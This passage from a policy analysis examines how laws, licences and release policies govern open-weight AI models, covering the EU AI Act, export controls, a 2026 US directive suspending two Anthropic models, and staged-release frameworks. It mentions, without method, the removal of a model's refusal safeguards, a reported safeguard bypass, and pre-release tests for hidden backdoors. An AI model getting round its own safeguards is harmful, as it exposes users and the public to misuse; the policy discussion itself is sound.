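The incident is also good evidence that open weights can help defenders, though it is a single case. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, it estimated the time saved itself, and it didn't compare GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that was allowed to do the work. Providers of hosted models can also make exceptions for defenders, as OpenAI has since done by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams greater access to its models' hacking abilities.

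Such a programme helps only organisations already approved when an attack begins, and they may still have to send sensitive logs to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test, in advance, a model they can run themselves. This is easier for a company with its own processors than for a small firm, which would probably have to rent them.

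## What laws, licences and release policies can still reach

A law can only regulate what people and companies do, so it can't delete a file from a drive that nobody knows about. Six parties may be involved between a model's training and a crime committed with an altered copy: the developer that decides to publish, the repository, the inference provider (a company that runs the model for customers), the computing supplier, the person who alters the model and the end user. Governments have written or proposed rules that affect all six, but the rules work best on those with a known address.

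### The decision to publish

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers whether or not they publish their weights. Since 2 August 2025, anyone putting a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 waives the first two duties if the licence is free and open-source and the weights and architecture are public. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence isn't free and open-source if it makes some commercial users sign a separate agreement, so Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify for the waiver.

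The waiver also excludes models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Tse and colleagues note that developers of such models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the licence is open. Gpt-oss-120b seems to fall below the line. Suppose each of its 2.1 million processor-hours ran at roughly the chip's theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, which never happens in practice:

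*2.1 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴*

The Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers, and Article 93 lets it ask them to withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal or recall would end access to a hosted model but not to downloaded copies of an open one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. The Code encourages open developers to put safeguards in place before release, provide clear documentation and warn later users.

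China may soon control some releases through export law. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export catalogue. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The controls would cover a restricted model that a customer abroad installs on its own machines, but not one accessed through an API. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, so the draft would not affect existing copies of GLM-5.3.

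It is less clear what would happen to the next GLM. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests a first release of restricted weights might need a licence. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 article from a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for openness. The shift is uncertain because the ministry also said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, and the consultation ran until 15 November. If Beijing tightened its policy, the world would lose access to future models from the country that now publishes most of the best ones, but would keep everything already released.

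The United States has mostly exempted published weights from export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the rule did not apply to weights that met the export regulations' definition of "published". The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, but the general exemption for published technology and software remains.

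Under the 2025 rule, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the rule, argues that this exemption undermines US export controls. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* raised a related worry, that rival states could use open models in military planning and learn enough from them to weaken chip controls. Controls would achieve little once anyone can download the weights, so the real gap is at the point of publication.

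US officials have shown little interest in restricting open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, indicated in August 2025 that the administration opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A year later the administration set up a voluntary safety review for frontier models, but Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that open-weight models from US companies were exempt. As of mid-October the government had not published the review's framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

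### Whether weights are speech

If the US government required a licence before publication, developers could argue that it was restricting speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. This reasoning is harder to apply to weights, because people don't read them to learn what their author thinks and mainly use them to run a machine. But researchers do publish and study weights as part of their scientific work.

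Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and prove that the film was unprotected. Similar rules for weights would allow a short review before release, but probably not a secret process with no deadline.

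The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so Hugging Face can refuse to host any model. Even if a court decided that weights were not speech, the government would gain power mainly over models not yet published.

### Repositories

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including model repositories, to let people report illegal content. A company that knows about such content and fails to act promptly can lose its protection from liability. The law helps only if the model itself is illegal, and in most countries a model without safeguards isn't. Repositories therefore rely largely on their own rules, and Hugging Face has applied its rules unevenly. Removing a model also doesn't affect copies people already have.

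Tse and colleagues nevertheless see distribution platforms and companies that deploy models as the main places where identities can still be checked and use monitored after release. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) goes further and proposes that the government ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban against repositories and cloud companies. Repositories could then use file hashes to find exact copies and compare weights to find many altered ones.

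### Inference providers and the June 2026 directive

A government can shut down a hosted model within hours. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

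Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic described the technique as narrow, said that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on that basis. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) that the department was allowing Anthropic to restore access.

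The order worked in practice, but its legal basis was doubtful. US rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The department has said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The same rules don't treat sharing a compiled program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens the department's possible counterargument that foreigners can distill a model from its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

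If the department sent OpenAI the same letter about gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could delete its repository, and American hosts that received similar letters might stop serving the model. But a laboratory in Berlin with the file on its own server could keep using it. The legal position would also be reversed. Giving someone the weights is much closer to a release of technology than answering a question is, but the exemption for published material would probably apply because anyone can already download the weights.

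An American order against a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 would have to start with the hosts and repositories, since the developer, Moonshot, is outside US jurisdiction. The order could still cut off many ordinary users, because few people can run K3 themselves.

### Computing suppliers

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. They make it harder to train large models there and to run them at scale, but they don't affect a model that fits on a laptop, such as gpt-oss-20b. They also don't prevent a criminal in an unrestricted country from renting a machine that can run K3.

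Identity checks might help police trace people who run models on rented computers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report when those customers trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Police would then have a customer's name, but no record of what the customer ran. Requiring cloud companies to monitor what customers run would expose the activity of hospitals and banks that rent machines for privacy.

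### People who alter models

In principle, licences also apply to altered copies. Many restrict how the model may be used, and some also have a termination clause. Under Meta's Llama licences, for example, Meta can end the rights of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the files. In its terms for Gemma 3, Google reserves the right to restrict use remotely, although it has no connection to a copy running offline. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers gpt-oss, has no use restrictions, so OpenAI can't use it to revoke the rights of someone who uses the model to write malware.

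To enforce a restriction, the publisher has to learn of the breach, show that the suspect model derives from its own, identify the person responsible and find a court with power over them. Comparing weights can settle whether the model is derived if the publisher can get the suspect file. Identifying the person responsible is usually much harder. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Meta would have had little practical ability to inspect the systems involved and confirm that the files had been deleted.

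Copyright binds everyone, but courts may decide that it doesn't protect model weights, because a training program, rather than a human author, produces them. A licence would then be only a contract, and someone who got the model from a torrent might never have agreed to it.

Restrictions also get lost as people make derivatives of derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that the declared licence changed 15 percent of the time between a model and its derivative. If each generation independently had that chance of dropping the original terms, a model five generations from the original would have only a 44 percent chance of still displaying them. The terms might still apply in law, but the person downloading the model wouldn't know about them. Licences work much better on businesses, because a large host that ignored Moonshot's requirement for a separate agreement would be easy to find and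 worth suing.

Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on a provider's duties, but only for the modification. According to Tse and colleagues, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest, as a rough measure, that a modification meets this test if it used more than a third as much computing as the original model's training.

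A third of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b would be about 700,000 processor-hours, or $2.1 million at $3 an hour. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards with about $4,400 of computing. The one-third threshold therefore excludes nearly everyone who removes safeguards and applies mainly to companies that do large amounts of further training. The Commission could argue that removing safeguards changes a model's systemic risk however little computing it takes, but it would still have to find the person who did it.

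A ban on possession reaches further than any of these rules because it applies to copies people already hold. The Crime and Policing Bill that the British government introduced in February 2025 included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Under such a law, police who find a tool on a seized computer don't have to prove what its owner made with it. This kind of ban suits tools with hardly any lawful use, but extending it to every model without safeguards would also criminalise many security researchers.

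### End users and labels

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible. People and organisations that use such a system to make deepfakes must disclose it, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The Act's exemptions for open-source software don't remove these duties. Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. The final amendment may set a different date.

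The marking duty applies to the provider of a system, such as an image app, and not to a file of weights, so a company that builds an app on an open model has to add the mark itself. Tse and colleagues call the lack of enforceable labelling a misuse risk in its own right, because people running a model at home can avoid labelling. The rule should make labels common on output from law-abiding services, but people may then trust unlabelled fakes more than they should.

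Ordinary criminal law avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which model was used. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, bans publishing fake sexual images of real people, whatever software produced them. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Release policies

Most of these rules have little effect once people have copies, so much depends on what developers do before releasing the weights. One option is a staged release, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai offered broader access through an API, and finally it released the weights.

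A staged release gives defenders time and may reveal a problem that laboratory tests missed. Its value depends on how long the stages last and whether the developer is prepared to stop. Z.ai's two weeks were enough to fix some urgent flaws but not to observe much real misuse. Casper and colleagues also mention intermediate forms of release, including hardware locking, but they expect locking to be useful only in niche applications.

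Developers can also test deliberately altered versions of a model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In the November 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues recommend that these tests cover fine-tuning, model editing, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging and hidden backdoors. They also recommend assessing the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, and repeating the affected tests when the training data, the model's tools or the form of release changes.

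The framework sets stricter triggers for open weights than for hosted models. A capability that would be tolerable behind a company's filters can count as dangerous once anyone can download it. The developer weighs four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after alteration, and how well society could withstand the harm. The result places the model in one of three zones:

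| Zone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights. The risk must be broadly acceptable even for versions without safeguards |
| Yellow | Restrict or stage access, for example by offering an API or admitting only vetted researchers |
| Red | Suspend the release and reassess |

The green zone's condition is demanding because it requires judging a model as if its safeguards were gone. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues accept that developers and platforms can only respond in other ways.

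The framework does not specify how much lower the triggers for open weights should be, and developers apply it to themselves. It also leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI systems, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes this worse. Z.ai helped write the framework after publishing GLM-5.3, a model whose refusals Anthropic could remove almost completely. Z.ai's next release will therefore be a better test of the framework, especially if the company publishes which zone it chose and why.

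### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, and for six image and video models, most of which earlier studies had linked to deepfakes. They counted how many mentioned five kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Language model families (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
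| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of altered versions | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Methods for tracing the model | 0 | 0 |

Gpt-oss was the only family with reported tests of altered versions. Other developers may have taken steps they didn't report, and some of the six that mentioned data filtering gave it only one to three sentences. Several developers also published separate safety filters, which Casper and colleagues left out because users can switch them off.

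The review describes practice in 2025, and some companies have since changed theirs. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training. The row on tracing is the most surprising, because a developer could prepare a weight fingerprint very cheaply. But developers have little reason to look for derivatives if they can't act on what they find.

### The dispute over restricting release

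People who want to restrict the release of models above some level of capability argue that publishing a model by mistake is permanent, while holding one back by mistake only delays its release. MacCarthy considers a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but wants them to face the same safety review as closed models, with a ban on those that fail. Critics reply that the review would be pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can remove closed models' safeguards too. A better answer would be to review the altered version, as the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework recommends.

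MacCarthy also rejects the argument that if models are banned, only outlaws will have them, comparing it to the case against gun control. MacCarthy argues that a ban would push such models off mainstream platforms and make them much less attractive to ordinary users. This is plausible, but MacCarthy goes too far in saying criminals would have to use a site like Hugging Face or a large cloud company, since they could also download a model by torrent and run it on their own hardware. The bigger weakness is that an American ban wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing abroad. MacCarthy accepts this and proposes an agreement with China, using access to the US market as leverage.

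Others would allow release and put the effort into defence. They argue that capable models will spread anyway, so governments should help people patch software faster and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Open weights help defenders too, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. The argument is much stronger for software that receives regular updates than for unpatched devices or pandemics, and patches don't protect a girl whose classmates have made a fake nude picture of her.

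A third group opposes restrictions because they concentrate power. An August 2026 industry letter published by Microsoft argues that open weights widen access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. The June directive is good evidence for this view. It was a single letter, sent without warning and on uncertain legal grounds, and it took two models away from every customer in the world. A company with its own copy of an open model could have carried on working. But users of open models still depend on a few developers for new models, and on chipmakers or cloud companies to run the largest ones.

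This group also says that restrictions constrain only people who obey the law. That is largely true of copies people already have, but how much it matters depends on the crime. Many people who make fake sexual images are casual users who may give up if the tool disappears from the sites they know, so restrictions on law-abiding platforms could prevent some of the harm. A biological attack might need only one determined group with one saved copy, so a restriction meant to prevent it would have to come before the weights were public.
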